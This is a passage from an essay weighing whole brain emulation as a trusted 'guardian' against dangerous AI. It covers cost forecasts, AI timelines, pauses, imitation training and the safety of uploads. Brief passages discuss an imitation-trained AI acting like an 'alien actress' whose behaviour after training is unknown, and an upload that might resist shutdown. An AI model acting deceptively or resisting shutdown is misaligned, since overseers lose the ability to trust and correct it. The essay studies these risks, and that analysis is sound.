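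Schons thinks researchers could accurately emulate an animal with fewer than a million neurons, such as a fruit fly, in three to eight years, probably for around $100 million. If they succeed, a convincing mouse emulation might follow in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He calls these figures optimistic. He allows for ten times the cost, and for delays of ten years for the mouse and 20 to 50 years for the human, which would push the human date to between the late 2060s and the late 2090s. His forecast is for a generic human brain, so a guardian copied from a chosen person would presumably take longer.

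Neuroscientists as a group are much less hopeful. Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025), in *What are memories made of?*, surveyed 312 of them in 2024. The median respondent gave a 10% chance of a human emulation by 2075, a 50% chance by 2125 and a 90% chance by 2200. The median date for a mouse emulation was 2065, and for the worm *C. elegans* it was 2045, which is about when Schons expects a human emulation.

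Part of this gap comes from differing definitions. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues asked about emulations that behave indistinguishably from the particular brain they copy, a stricter standard than Schons's and closer to what a guardian would need. They also ran the survey before Google Research released PATHFINDER, the tracing system that has cut checking time. Only 12% of the memory specialists and 7% of the conference attendees they contacted responded. Still, many respondents thought the goal might be impossible even in principle. Their median estimate was a 40% chance that a preserved brain could yield a faithful emulation, rising to 62% if researchers had also recorded that brain's activity while it was alive.

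Forecasters on Metaculus, a public prediction site, fall in between. As of October 2025, 173 of them had answered *When will the human brain first be successfully emulated in full?* (2019). Their forecasts had a central date of November 2073 and a range from 2042 to 2207.

Schons has probably studied the engineering more closely than most of the survey's respondents, but he also led a report openly meant to attract people to the field, so it is hard to say whom to trust. The comparison with AI doesn't depend much on whom we trust.

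### What a human brain would cost to map

The wiring map is the easiest part of the project to price. Schons estimates that mapping the first worm in the 1980s cost about $16,500 per neuron. Recent projects on small animals have cost about $100 per neuron. Rodent neurons are much more complex, and he puts the cost of checking the map alone at about $1,000 per neuron. At that price, checking 86 billion human neurons would cost $86 trillion, most of the world economy's annual output. Mapping a human brain for $1 billion would require a total cost of about one cent per neuron, 100,000 times less than that checking cost. For a mouse, with 70 million neurons, $10 per neuron would keep the total under $1 billion.

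The $1,000 figure may be too high. Schons also cites a 2023 report from the Wellcome Trust, a research charity, which estimated that checking a whole mouse brain would cost $7 billion to $21 billion, or $100 to $300 per neuron. At that rate, checking a human brain would still cost $9 trillion to $26 trillion.

PATHFINDER almost solves the problem for mice. Its neural network learned what real neurons look like from thousands of human-checked examples, so it can reject biologically implausible joins between fragments. If its 84-fold gain in checking speed cut costs by the same factor, checking a neuron would cost about $12 instead of $1,000. But checking a whole human brain would still cost about $1 trillion, so mapping one requires software that needs almost no human checking.

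E11 Bio, a nonprofit, hopes to make tracing neurons easier. It gives each neuron its own combination of proteins, which researchers stain with coloured antibodies. Software can then follow a neuron by its colour instead of picking out its outline in a grey image. The method may be harder to use in people than in mice. djbinder points out that related methods based on DNA barcodes need a virus to infect every neuron while the brain is alive.

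Expansion microscopy could lower the cost of imaging. djbinder estimates that imaging a human brain with today's electron microscopes would take 190,000 microscope-years and cost around $100 billion. The best expansion method so far would take about 900,000 microscope-years because its developers used slow optics. Faster optics could reduce this to 16,000 microscope-years and about $4 billion, but nobody has yet combined them with expansion at the resolution needed to trace every neuron.

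If software takes over the checking, Schons expects a first mouse map to cost a few hundred million dollars and a first human map about $100 billion. This seems inconsistent with his forecast of tens of billions for a complete human emulation, since the map is only one part of it. He may have priced the map at today's costs for microscopes and storage, whereas the emulation is two decades away.

All of these projections assume that costs will fall much faster than they have in the past. The cost per neuron fell about 165-fold between 1986 and 2024. At that average rate, it would take about 70 more years to fall from $100 to one cent. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* projects a cost of about $1 per neuron by 2030, which would put a map of a human brain at $86 billion.

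Other parts of the project are harder to price. To learn how neurons change with experience, researchers could grow them in dishes, stimulate them, and then destroy them to measure their molecular state. djbinder estimates that one million measurements would cost about $100 million and 100 million measurements would cost $5 billion to $10 billion, but nobody knows how many an emulation would need.

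The finished upload would also be expensive to run. djbinder's central estimate is $40,000 an hour, for the equivalent of 20,000 H100s. The 41 Metaculus forecasters answering a similar question gave a central estimate of $7,620 per hour of the upload's own time, with a range of $138 to $381,000.

### The pace of AI at the end of 2026

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), by the evaluator METR, reported that AI "time horizons" are doubling about every 3.6 months. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. Time horizons were about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on METR's newer tasks, most of which involve software.

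OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. If METR's trend continued until then, time horizons would double a little over four more times, to around 500 hours, or about three months of full-time work.

An automated AI researcher would not necessarily be a superintelligence, and trends like METR's can slow down. But the gap is wide enough to allow for large errors. Even if OpenAI missed its target by 15 years, its automated researcher would arrive in 2043, still before Schons's optimistic date for a generic human emulation.

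Almost all forecasters expect human-level AI to come before uploading. On Metaculus' *Will human brain emulation be the first successful route* (2016), 434 forecasters gave a 1% chance that emulation would be the first route to human-level digital intelligence. In July 2026, Metaculus forecasters gave a 0.5% chance that mind uploading would come before AGI (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual work that people can). djbinder, who expects AGI within five to ten years, sees essentially no overlap between the dates for AGI and those for uploading.

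### Whether AI could speed up uploading

Rapid progress in AI might also make uploading possible sooner. Schons expects extraordinary gains in some parts of the work, but doubts that they will multiply across the whole. The work consists of dozens of steps that depend on earlier ones, and many involve handling tissue, where chemistry and physics limit the speed. Researchers in the field also need years of hands-on training and expensive equipment. New findings could add to the work, for instance if an accurate model turned out to need hundreds of different molecular labels.

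AI can take over some steps of uploading much more easily than others. The researcher David Dalrymple, known as davidad, ranked them in *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, a 2023 discussion on LessWrong. Deep learning was already tracing neurons by 2017. He expected AI to help next with modelling the brain's activity, then with controlling microscopes and then with designing them. He thought the hardest job to automate would be managing the manufacture and repair of the microscopes, which would take something close to a superintelligence running its own fleet of robots. Sandberg, who took part in the discussion, worried more about working out why a model's results don't match an experiment. The fault could be in the simulation, the scan or the experiment, or the model could lack some biology that nobody has thought of.

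The best case for a large speed-up comes from djbinder, who is otherwise sceptical about uploads. Suppose that AGI arrived tomorrow. Software and experimental design would stop being bottlenecks, which leaves mainly physical work:

- Learning how neurons compute and change would take 3 to 12 months. Each batch of lab-grown neurons needs one to three months to mature, and the project would probably need at least two batches.
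- Testing the method on mice would take 2 to 4 months, including time to fix at least one or two mistakes.
- Preparing, scanning and reconstructing a human brain would take another 2 to 4 months.

djbinder puts the total at about six months if everything goes right, and thinks that more than 12 is more realistic. (The stages add up to between 7 and 20 months if none of them overlap.) The scan would be a huge industrial job. At 16,000 microscope-years, finishing in three months would take 64,000 microscopes, and manufacturers currently make a few hundred comparable ones a year. These are rough figures. djbinder notes that the AI model Claude Opus 4.6 helped with the essay and wrote most of the appendices, which contain many of the underlying calculations.

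The two estimates conflict less than they seem to, because Schons has in mind AI that helps human scientists, while djbinder imagines AI that has removed every obstacle except the physical ones. A lag of a year or two after AGI seems plausible for a first working emulation but too short for a guardian, because people would want to know how the upload behaves over many years before giving it so much power. djbinder thinks early emulations could run at up to about five times human speed, so observing ten years of an emulation's life would take at least two years.

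Even a six-month lag is a problem for the guardian proposal. An AI able to do all this would be very close to the kind of AI that the guardian was meant to prevent, or already past it. Its builders would have little reason to trust the upload unless they trusted the AI that made it, and in that case they could probably trust the AI to do the guarding too. Rival laboratories could also use those six months to build something stronger.

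A narrower AI might avoid this problem. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in his essay series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, mentions a "scientist AI" that helps develop whole brain emulation without being a full superintelligence. This could work if the AI were very good at neuroscience but not dangerous in other ways. But other developers would have to hold back their more general systems while it worked on emulation, so this plan also depends on delaying AI.

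### Crash programmes and pauses

Turchin, who proposed an upload as guardian, concluded that uploads are attractive only if there is a lot of time. Supporters could try to finish the uploads sooner or delay AI until the uploads are ready.

davidad's crash programme took the first approach. He thought that unlimited funding might produce uploads before 2040, and the idea was to run alignment researchers faster than real time. In *Does davidad’s uploading moonshot work?* he worked out the cost of the microscopes. The brain and spinal cord have a volume of about 1,400 cubic centimetres. Expanding them elevenfold in each direction gives about 1.9 cubic metres of material. A light-sheet microscope covers about 10⁻¹⁴ cubic metres per second, so imaging everything takes 1.9 × 10¹⁴ seconds of microscope time. To finish in ten years, the project would need about 600,000 microscopes, which at $200,000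 each would cost $120 billion.

This comes to about 6 million microscope-years, nearly 400 times djbinder's figure of 16,000. Much of the difference comes from the faster optics djbinder assumes, but a gap this large suggests neither number is reliable.

davidad also described a much cheaper route using synchrotrons, which are particle accelerators that produce intense X-rays. He estimated that 300 synchrotron beamlines could do the job in ten years for $3 billion. However, X-rays can distinguish very few protein labels, and he thought it about 70% likely that the proteins in neurons' membranes would be an obstacle. The cheap route would work only if a neuron's shape and location were enough to predict its proteins. To find out, researchers would first have to develop the protein labels anyway, and use them on samples from every area of the brain.

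Another objection was that the uploads might be unable to learn. davidad agreed that this was likely with every method he knew of. One commenter argued that such uploads would add little, because GPT-4 could already answer questions quickly from existing knowledge, whereas real research means building new understanding over weeks and months. davidad thought they might still be useful if people could break large problems into pieces small enough to solve without learning. But he thought even uploads that could learn would not save the world, which was partly why he was no longer pursuing uploading.

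Extra funding would be slow to help. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. Hiring, training and building laboratories take years, so djbinder expects it to have basically no useful effect if AGI is less than five years away. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues that an unfinished programme could also do harm by speeding up AI.

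The other option is to hold AI back. Carlsmith discusses several "waystations", or intermediate goals that would make the rest of the path easier, among them a global pause on the most advanced AI and enhanced human labour, such as uploads. As he understands it, MIRI's leaders favour a pause first, then enhanced humans who would work out how to align AI. He adds that emulation might take so long that a pause could well be necessary.

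The pause might have to last a very long time. In djbinder's simple model, a pause has a constant risk h of collapsing each month, so it survives T months with probability e^(−hT). If uploads take 12 months, a pause with a 20% yearly risk of collapse has an 80% chance of lasting long enough. If they arrive in 2048, the yearly risk can be at most about 1% for the same 80% chance. If they arrive in 2125, the neuroscientists' median date, it can be at most about 0.2%.

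But the 12-month figure assumes AGI already exists. Countries that paused early would have to maintain the pause for decades. If they waited until they had AGI to help with the neuroscience, they might need to pause for only a year or two, but they would first have to build a very capable AI and hope it was safe to use.

A long pause would also weaken the case for a guardian, because governments would already be doing its job. They might still want uploads to work on alignment, or to take over if the agreement to pause began to fail.

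djbinder uses the same model to estimate the value of funding uploads now. Spending $100 million before AGI would bring them forward by about 0.3 months. This would matter only if the pause would otherwise have collapsed in that short interval. If Δ is the time saved, the probability is roughly hΔe^(−hT). It is highest when h = 1/T, where it equals Δ/(eT), or about 0.9% for a 12-month project. djbinder lowers this to 0.3%, because the real risk of collapse is unlikely to be exactly the one that maximises the benefit.

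The other inputs are a 10% chance that uploads would be useful at all, a 10% chance that geopolitics would then allow a pause, and a ten-percentage-point cut in the risk of catastrophe if the uploads arrived in time. Multiplying all the inputs gives a risk reduction of about three in a million for $100 million. The two 10% figures are guesses. Raising both to 50% would make the benefit 25 times larger, but there would still be a benefit only if countries had already agreed to stop the race.

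## Shortcuts to an upload, and the danger of partial results

Both proposals need a program that thinks and chooses as a trusted person would, and scanning a brain may not be the only way to get one. Turchin looked for substitutes because he thought scanning had fallen so far behind the rest of AI that discussing it was purely theoretical. His substitutes, and a more detailed proposal from 2025, skip some or all of the copying. They might arrive sooner than a scanned upload, but people would have less reason to trust them.

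### A brain built from modules

Turchin's main substitute is a functional model of the brain. Engineers would divide the brain into blocks, such as the hippocampus, which helps form new memories, and connect them as they are in a real brain. Each block is a black box, so its builders must match its inputs and outputs but can use any machine-learning method inside it. They could also add brain-scan data as it became available. Turchin expected robotics companies to do much of this work anyway, because a household robot has to understand speech, read a situation and obey commands safely.

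This avoids modelling single neurons, but engineers would still need recordings of each block's inputs and outputs, and nobody can make detailed recordings across a living human brain. Turchin worried that a simple and effective model of the brain would be the kind of universal AI that the guardian is supposed to prevent. He suggested encrypting the contents of the blocks. Encryption might stop outsiders from taking the design, but it would do little to restrain the builders.

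A functional model would be generic, so Turchin added a step he called sideloading, in which engineers would adjust the model until it behaved like a particular person. He saw no clear way to give it that person's memories except to put it through the same education again.

Turchin also considered the more radical idea that human minds are mostly the product of training. Children who grow up without human company never fully learn language, and some people with severely abnormal brains behave much like anyone else. So a blank network with roughly the brain's layout, raised like a child or shown videos of human life, might learn to be human and even believe it was human. The evidence shows that upbringing is necessary, but not that it is enough. Turchin also cites monkeys that pick up gestures and smoking from people, but they remain monkeys however long they live with us. A network raised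 this way would also be a new person, not a copy of someone people already trust.

### Training a system to imitate one person

The 2025 proposal *Alignment as uploading with more steps* rests on the conjecture that an AI can be closely aligned with a person only if it contains an emulation of that person, whether or not anyone meant to put one there. An AI that learns what someone wants by watching them needs an increasingly detailed model of them to predict their wishes across more tasks, and that model may eventually amount to an upload. If so, developers might as well aim for the upload from the start and train a system to imitate the person.

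The trouble is that imitation training asks for more than imitation. The system sees a situation x and gives a probability Q to each action the person might take. After the person takes action a, the system receives a score:

score = log Q(a | x)

A perfect simulation of the person, run once, produces one plausible action but not the probability of that action. To estimate the probability, the system would have to run the simulation many times and count how often the action occurs, and if the action is a paragraph of text, hardly any two runs will match. The best predictor may therefore be a system that is smarter than the person and works out what they will do without simulating them. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky compares it to an alien actress playing a human. She can perform flawlessly without sharing any of the character's feelings, and nobody knows what she will do after the play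 ends.

The proposal's remedy is to make prediction so easy that the system gains nothing by being cleverer than the person. If the system's inputs fully determined the action, a single run of a simulation would also be a perfect prediction. So the trainers would add recordings from the person's brain and body to the inputs. At first this makes the task too easy, because a fresh recording may show an action that the brain has already chosen. The trainers would therefore supply older and older recordings. If b is the brain recording and k is its age, the system has to estimate

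Q(a_t | b_(t−k), x_(t−k), …, x_t)

As k grows, the system has to fill in more of the thinking that happened between the recording and the action. The author would start with an untrained network, never a large existing model, so that a failed copy would probably not begin much smarter than the person it was meant to copy.

In a note at the top of the essay, the author names the biggest obstacle, which is that the system must never need to predict the outside world. If W is everything outside the person, then W must add nothing once the system has its inputs:

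P(a_t | inputs, W) = P(a_t | inputs)

Suppose the person is answering a friend's messages, but the system doesn't receive them. To predict the replies, it has to guess what the friend wrote, so training rewards it for learning about the friend, the news and anything else that might come up. This brings back the problem of the alien actress. The author proposes training in a very carefully constructed environment, but is unsure how hard this would be in practice.

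Recording everything that reaches a person probably gets harder as training goes on. It is manageable for ten seconds in a quiet room, but to train a copy to reproduce a day's thinking, the trainers would need everything the person saw and heard that day. They could keep the room bare to make this easier, but a person in a bare room makes few of the decisions that a guardian would face.

The proposal also needs brain recordings detailed enough to nearly determine what someone does next. Existing methods can track only a tiny fraction of a living person's neurons individually, so the proposal would require better neurotechnology, though perhaps nothing as demanding as a complete scan.

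The copy would also have to keep learning as the person would, and the author is still looking for a theory of how to train for that. One reader objected that machine-learning systems are notorious for failing in conditions unlike their training. The author replied that researchers are making progress on this, and hopes that early failures will be mild enough to allow several attempts. That hope is reasonable for a research assistant, which people can switch off, but much less comforting for a guardian, which would face the situations that matter most after taking power.

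Even a successful copy would be slow and expensive compared with ordinary AI. The author expects the gap to widen as computing grows, so the plan still requires either a pause on more dangerous AI or some way for the copy to improve itself without changing its values. In the discussion below the essay, the author also suggested a more modest use, in which a copy that ran for only twenty seconds could warn its original that they were about to regret a line of reasoning.

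### Copies of real people made with language models

Developers already do a crude kind of sideloading by giving a language model a long description of a person and asking it to answer as that person would. One reader of *Alignment as uploading with more steps* reported that a group of friends was building an open-source version with a very large prompt and getting surprisingly good results. Controlled experiments are a better guide, because builders tend to judge their own copies generously.

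The best-known experiment is by Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*. They had an AI interview 1,052 Americans for about two hours each, and gave each transcript to a language model that then answered questions in that person's place. The participants answered the same questions themselves, and did so again two weeks later. On the General Social Survey, a long-running questionnaire about attitudes and behaviour, the models matched about 69% of people's answers. The people matched about 81% of their own earlier answers. The headline result divides one figure by the other:

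69% / 81% ≈ 0.85

The copies got nearly a third of the answers wrong, so the score of 0.85 doesn't mean they were 85% accurate. Models given only demographic facts, such as age and sex, scored 0.71 on the same scale, so learning about the individual in a two-hour interview added 0.14. The copies were worse at predicting decisions. In economic games, where participants chose how to share or risk money, they scored 0.66 on a similar measure based on correlations, compared with 0.80 on a personality test.

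*A Mega-Study of Digital Twins* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) set a harder test. Each "digital twin" was a language model supplied with an American panel member's answers to hundreds of earlier questions. The people and their twins then completed 19 new studies and were compared on 164 outcomes. The correlation between a person's answer and the twin's was only about 0.2 on average, so the twins accounted for about 4% of the variation between people. The twins' answers also varied less than people's did. Individual detail helped the twins predict how people differed from one another, but did little to help them predict a particular person's exact answer.

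The two studies measure different things, so 0.85 and 0.2 aren't directly comparable. Still, copies that do well on familiar survey questions seem to do much worse on new tasks. Both studies used models that are now well out of date, and current ones would probably do better. But like the model trained on a diary, they would still have to guess at whatever an interview didn't cover.

Surveys are also an easy test for a copy. They mostly ask about opinions that people have already formed and can put into words, and they offer so few answers that many quite different minds would choose the same ones. A guardian would have to decide from ambiguous evidence whether to shut down a laboratory, perhaps while someone was trying to deceive it, and keep making such decisions for years. To test whether a copy could do this, researchers would have to compare it with its original over long periods, on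 decisions unlike any in the data used to build it. Even then, they could not observe how the original would behave with a guardian's power, because no human has ever had it.

### Partial emulations and who would use them

Scanning a brain avoids many of these problems, but the research could be dangerous long before it produces an upload. It would first produce partial emulations, which are working models of some part or aspect of the brain. These might include a simulated neuron that stays accurate for weeks, or a simulated piece of mouse cortex that learns. AI developers could use such models to build neuromorphic AI, which borrows working principles from the brain without copying any person.

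Participants in a two-day workshop after the 2011 Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI, took this risk seriously. They thought that neuromorphic AI would probably come before uploads, and that work on emulation would, if anything, bring superintelligence sooner. Their best guess was that humanity should not speed up emulation, even though they saw only about a 14% chance of a good outcome if AI built from scratch came first. These were rough judgements, and the workshop's report acknowledged many shortcomings in how it had collected them.

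One objection at the time was that an accurate model of a neuron is no closer to a mind than a transistor is. But evolution has shaped neurons into good parts for building intelligence, and the brain is a working example of how to connect them. Some of the brain's subsystems are much simpler than the whole brain, so developers could begin with those.

Eth (2017), in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, compared the three routes and agreed with Bostrom that neuromorphic AI would be the least safe. It would be messier than an AI built from scratch, which would make it harder to give it a chosen set of values, and it would lack the compassion and other safeguards that come with copying a whole person. Plotting expected safety against similarity to the human brain gives a J-shaped curve. Safety falls at first as the design becomes messier, then rises steeply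 as the system starts to inherit human values.

Eth based the curve on argument rather than data, so nobody knows where it turns upward. This matters because he places a generic emulation somewhere between neuromorphic AI and an upload of a particular person, and Schons expects the first human emulations to be generic. The first successful emulation might therefore be much less safe than the upload its supporters had in mind.

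Eth also explained why neuromorphic AI, the dangerous version, is easier to build than an upload. Its developers need only some general principles and can fill any gaps with their own algorithms, while an upload requires an enormous amount of detail about one brain.

He nevertheless wanted uploads to come first, and proposed improving their chances by developing nanoscale neural probes, devices that would observe activity inside the synapses of a living brain. He thought uploads would probably need these probes, while neuromorphic AI might not. The probes would also help neuromorphic AI overtake AI built from scratch, but he expected uploads and neuromorphic AI to arrive close together, so a few years' advantage was more likely to change which of those two came first.

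This idea is clever but fragile. Eth acknowledges that the probes would also advance the neuroscience that neuromorphic AI depends on. Sandberg and Bostrom thought that electron microscopes and laboratory experiments could be enough without probes, and most of the recent progress has come from microscopes. The close race between uploads and neuromorphic AI also matters less now that AI systems designed without close reference to the brain are so far ahead of both.

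### Why machine learning weakens the case for trust

Critics of emulation research have since extended this argument. An upload needs accurate models of many kinds of neuron, the rules by which synapses change, the wiring and the innate drives, and researchers won't solve all of these at once. They will be able to copy part of a human brain before they can copy a whole one. An AI company could take that part, or a mouse cortex, make it many times larger and train it on whatever it liked. The harm could begin once partial results are good enough to be useful to someone else, while nearly all the benefit of the research depends on having a complete person who can help.

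The critics' most interesting point concerns machine learning. Researchers will be missing a great deal of data about any human brain, and the natural solution is to train the model until it works, as Lappalainen and colleagues did with their model of the fly's visual system. But in a human emulation, it is much easier to measure whether the system does something useful than whether it does it as that person would. Training will therefore tend to find a method that works, which may or may not be the human one. The result might be just like the person for thirty seconds and then drift away as its artificial learning rules took over.

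Even small errors in those rules could matter. Drugs, hormones and lack of sleep affect how people learn and handle their emotions but don't make them incoherent. An emulation with slightly wrong learning rules might resemble someone on long-term medication, still recognisable but with a changed temperament. Its builders could easily miss the change in a short test.

I expect this to be a problem for any realistic upload project, because no one has a plan for measuring everything directly. The shortcuts fully share it. Turchin's functional model consists almost entirely of filled gaps, and he lists both functional brain models and networks trained to mimic people as types of neuromorphic AI. But he thought a functional model would reveal less than a scanned brain, because it contains only what its builders put in. Supporters therefore face a tradeoff, because a scanned upload would deserve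 more trust than a functional model but might reveal more about how human intelligence works.

There are ways to try to avoid the danger, but each has a serious cost:

- Researchers could leave out the rules for long-term learning. The emulation would then stay accurate only for seconds or minutes, and would have the same limits as davidad's uploads that couldn't learn.
- They could work in secret until the upload was finished. This would mean keeping a large project, with many specialists and suppliers, from leaking for many years.
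- They could copy the brain without trying to understand it. In practice they would need small test models to check their methods, and a tool that copies a whole brain can also copy part of one.

### How much danger the research would add

Turchin replied that most of the damage had already been done. Neural networks are loosely modelled on the brain, and he called their success "in some sense triumph of neuromorphic AI". Many messy, brain-like systems already existed, so he thought a few more would add little danger. He also thought the brain held few important ideas still to be found, and that developers mainly needed time and hardware to test the ones they had.

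The critics, by contrast, think few ideas have passed from neuroscience to AI so far, because neuroscientists have understood so little about the brain. Turchin is right that AI borrowed the basic idea of a network of simple neurons, but we can't infer from this whether the brain has anything else to offer. It seems to, since people learn to speak from far fewer words than a language model needs, and their brains run on about 20 watts.

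Some investors are betting on it. In June 2026 the startup Flourish raised $500 million at a valuation of $2.5 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos* (2026). Amazon founder Jeff Bezos provided about a fifth of the money, and the other investors included Alphabet's venture arm, GV. Flourish wants to build AI models that use much less power than large language models, and says that a server-grade graphics card uses about 30 times as much energy as the brain to process information. Tech Times' *Jeff Bezos Bets On Flourish* (2026) describes the company's method as reverse-engineering real neurons, and one of its neuroscientists has talked about collecting data at several scales to find the brain's core algorithm.

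Flourish describes itself as building neuromorphic AI and is not trying to upload anyone. It is likely to use any results that emulation researchers publish, which supports the critics' claim that someone would use partial results. But it also gives some support to Turchin's reply, because a company with $500 million can collect much of the data itself, whatever emulation researchers decide to do.

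Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2023 that mapping the brain's wiring should count as an exception. In his view, the dangerous secret is how the cortex learns, and a complete wiring map would add little to what is already available. Neuroscientists have published thousands of papers on the cortex and mapped a cubic millimetre of it in the mouse. A map also captures the brain at a single moment, so it reveals more about what an animal has learned than about how it learns.

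Byrnes hopes the map would help researchers study a different part of the brain. The innate drives behind feelings such as loneliness and compassion depend on a few thousand small groups of neurons, mostly deep in the brain, and researchers carefully describe only about ten more each year. At that rate the work would take centuries. A wiring map could show researchers which groups to study first, and their findings might help developers build an AI that cares about people.

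He argues persuasively for wiring maps, but he doesn't defend uploading. He says that if someone announced a brain emulation project without giving details, he would guess, without much confidence, that it would do more harm than good. The critics accept that mapping alone may be safer than the rest of the work, but they worry that a published mouse map would make it easier for someone to build a mouse emulation and then enlarge its cortex.

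Another reply is that copying a brain doesn't mean understanding it. AI developers can inspect every number inside a language model and still can't explain how it produces its answers, so a neuron-by-neuron copy might be just as opaque. That is true, but developers improved language models for years without understanding them, mostly by making them bigger and training them longer, and they could try the same with a copied piece of cortex.

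Some supporters of uploading also say that AI companies are advancing so fast that they don't need help from neuroscience. Critics answer that this undermines the case for uploads. If an upload could do something decisive that AI cannot, the project that made it must have put that ability into a computer, where others could take it. This is a strong argument against uploads as brilliant researchers, but a weaker one against the guardian, whose main advantage is supposed to be that people can trust it. An upload no cleverer than existing AI could still be worth having if it really had the judgement of a known and decent person. The supporters' claim is less reassuring during a pause on AI, when brain research could become a legal way to find the algorithms that the pause was meant to keep out of reach.

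The critics allow for a few other exceptions. Partial emulations might be harder to exploit than they fear, or an emulation without learning might be both easy to build and useful. A company such as Flourish might also work out the brain's learning methods before anyone finished an upload. An upload project would then reveal little that was new, and racing to finish it could make sense, but only if it finished before the company turned the same methods into a dangerous AI.

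## Whether a copied person would be safe to run

Suppose that someone does make a faithful upload of a decent person. Turchin calls this an "intrinsically safe" kind of AI, because it wouldn't kill everyone as soon as somebody switched it on, and people could fix its faults as they found them. Salamon, in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk on joint work with Shulman, similarly calls uploads "a relatively known quantity compared to AIs". The case for safety has four main premises:

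- The copy has the original's values, so nobody has to align a second agent with human wishes.
- Its abilities start at the human level and rise only in steps that people can measure and reverse.
- People already know how people go wrong.
- People can test the copy before they give it any power.

### Whose values the copy would have

Turchin thinks alignment is hard largely because the weaker of two very different agents has to control the stronger. Nobody knows how the brain stores values, and an instruction that is harmless for a weak system may be dangerous for a powerful one. Copying a person avoids having to write human values down. Eth thinks it would be extremely hard to specify fairness or happiness explicitly for a machine, whereas an upload of a compassionate person would already be compassionate.

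This is the best argument for uploads, but it shows only that the upload would have one person's values. Everyone else would still have to get a stranger with its own wishes to do what they wanted. Salamon said that uploads have our values but that this has its downsides, and showed a picture of soldiers marching.

Turchin lists many human traits that would be undesirable in a guardian, including anger, bias, a sex drive and a tendency to abuse power. Most people would also rather not be switched off when their work is finished. AI developers worry that a machine might learn to resist shutdown, but a copied person could want to resist it from the start. Turchin replies that bad behaviour isn't the default for humans, and that the builders could choose someone with known values who had spent years preparing to be copied and restarted.

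Salamon, in *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI*, adds that people could use existing psychology to choose candidates and design institutions before the technology arrived. This is an advantage over an AI of unknown design, though a person's record in ordinary life may not predict what they would do with great power. She also reports an informal poll at a 2009 workshop, in which the vast majority thought uploads would make the arrival of advanced AI safer. The poll is better evidence of the participants' views than of how safe uploads would be.

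Eth argues that even an unsafe upload would be less dangerous than other unsafe AIs, because the world already had seven billion human-level minds when he wrote and none had taken over. This argument is reassuring about one upload running at human speed, but much less so about one that runs far faster or in many copies.

### Small errors and changes of character

Eth and Turchin both find the brain's tolerance of damage reassuring. People recover from small strokes and keep functioning as neurons die, so an emulation with minor errors might also keep functioning. But brain damage can change a person's character while leaving their abilities intact.

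A well-known example is EVR, a financial controller at a house-building firm who had a tumour removed from beneath the front of his brain at 35. According to *Gender and Hemispheric Asymmetries in Acquired Sociopathy* (de Oliveira-Souza, Paranhos and colleagues, 2019), his cognitive performance stayed normal, but he lost his social tact and went bankrupt, and his wife and friends abandoned him. Neurologists call such a change acquired sociopathy and link it mainly to damage in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the lower middle part of the frontal lobes.

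Saver and Damasio (1991), in *Preserved Access and Processing of Social Knowledge in a Patient with Acquired Sociopathy*, gave the patient EVR hypothetical social problems. He answered them normally, which showed that he still knew how people ought to behave, but he handled real social situations badly. An upload with a similar fault could discuss ethics very well, and its testers might not notice the fault until the upload was given a job.

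Such cases show that this can happen, but not how often. De Oliveira-Souza and colleagues found 85 cases in the medical literature, which they considered surprisingly few for such a long historical record. They also cite patients with extensive damage to both frontal lobes who never became antisocial. The cause is also sometimes doubtful. One of the 85 is Charles Whitman, who killed 16 people in 1966 and left a note asking for an autopsy. The autopsy found a small tumour pressing on his amygdala, a region that helps regulate fear and aggression. But according to *Forensic neuropathology*, a 2026 review, most experts involved in the case stressed that nobody could establish a link between the tumour and the killings.

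No single brain region seems to be responsible for aggression after brain injury, so builders couldn't protect an upload's character by copying one region with special care. Miller, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Lesion network mapping of focal injury-related aggression*, studied 61 people who had become aggressive after a brain injury. No region accounted for even half of the injuries. The researchers used scans of 1,000 healthy people to work out which regions each injured spot normally connects with. In the larger of two groups (47 people), the injuries mostly had links to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex. Reports mentioned criminal behaviour in 25 of these 47 people. That share is probably inflated, because the study included 11 people solely because of their violent crimes.

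Drugs may be a better guide than injuries. A lesion damages one place, while a mistake in an emulation could easily affect the whole brain, for instance if the modellers got the strength of dopamine slightly wrong everywhere. Weintraub and colleagues (2010), in *Impulse Control Disorders in Parkinson Disease*, examined 3,090 patients, many of whom were taking dopamine agonists, drugs that imitate dopamine. Of those on the drugs, 17.1% had a problem with compulsive gambling, buying, sex or eating, compared with 6.9% of the others. Doctors hadn't assigned the drugs at random, so the drugs may not explain the whole difference, but the compulsions often fade when patients lower the dose.

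Even normal variation in brain chemistry has effects. A common variant of the gene COMT, which affects how fast the front of the brain breaks down dopamine, is measurably associated with working memory. djbinder, who cites the same gene, thinks it quite possible that an uploaded person would be "effectively drunk or insane". Such severe faults would be easy to notice, but a slightly weaker conscience or a slightly greater appetite for risk would be much harder to spot.

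Errors in the wiring map could also change what the upload remembers. *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation* (Linssen and Koene, 2025) notes that manual checks of a fruit-fly larva's wiring map suggested the map was missing some real connections. If memories depend on connections, similar omissions in a human map could erase or distort memories. The upload might then have the original person's temperament but lack the experience that taught that person to be careful.

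### What testing could establish

Turchin proposes testing the upload to address most of these worries. Linssen and Koene, who work at the Carboncopies Foundation, a nonprofit that promotes brain emulation, describe possible tests. Some would compare the firing of simulated neurons with recordings from real ones. Others would measure memory, planning, language, motor skills and social understanding, or ask about events that only the original would remember. The aim would be to match the original rather than score well, so an upload of someone with dyslexia should have dyslexia too.

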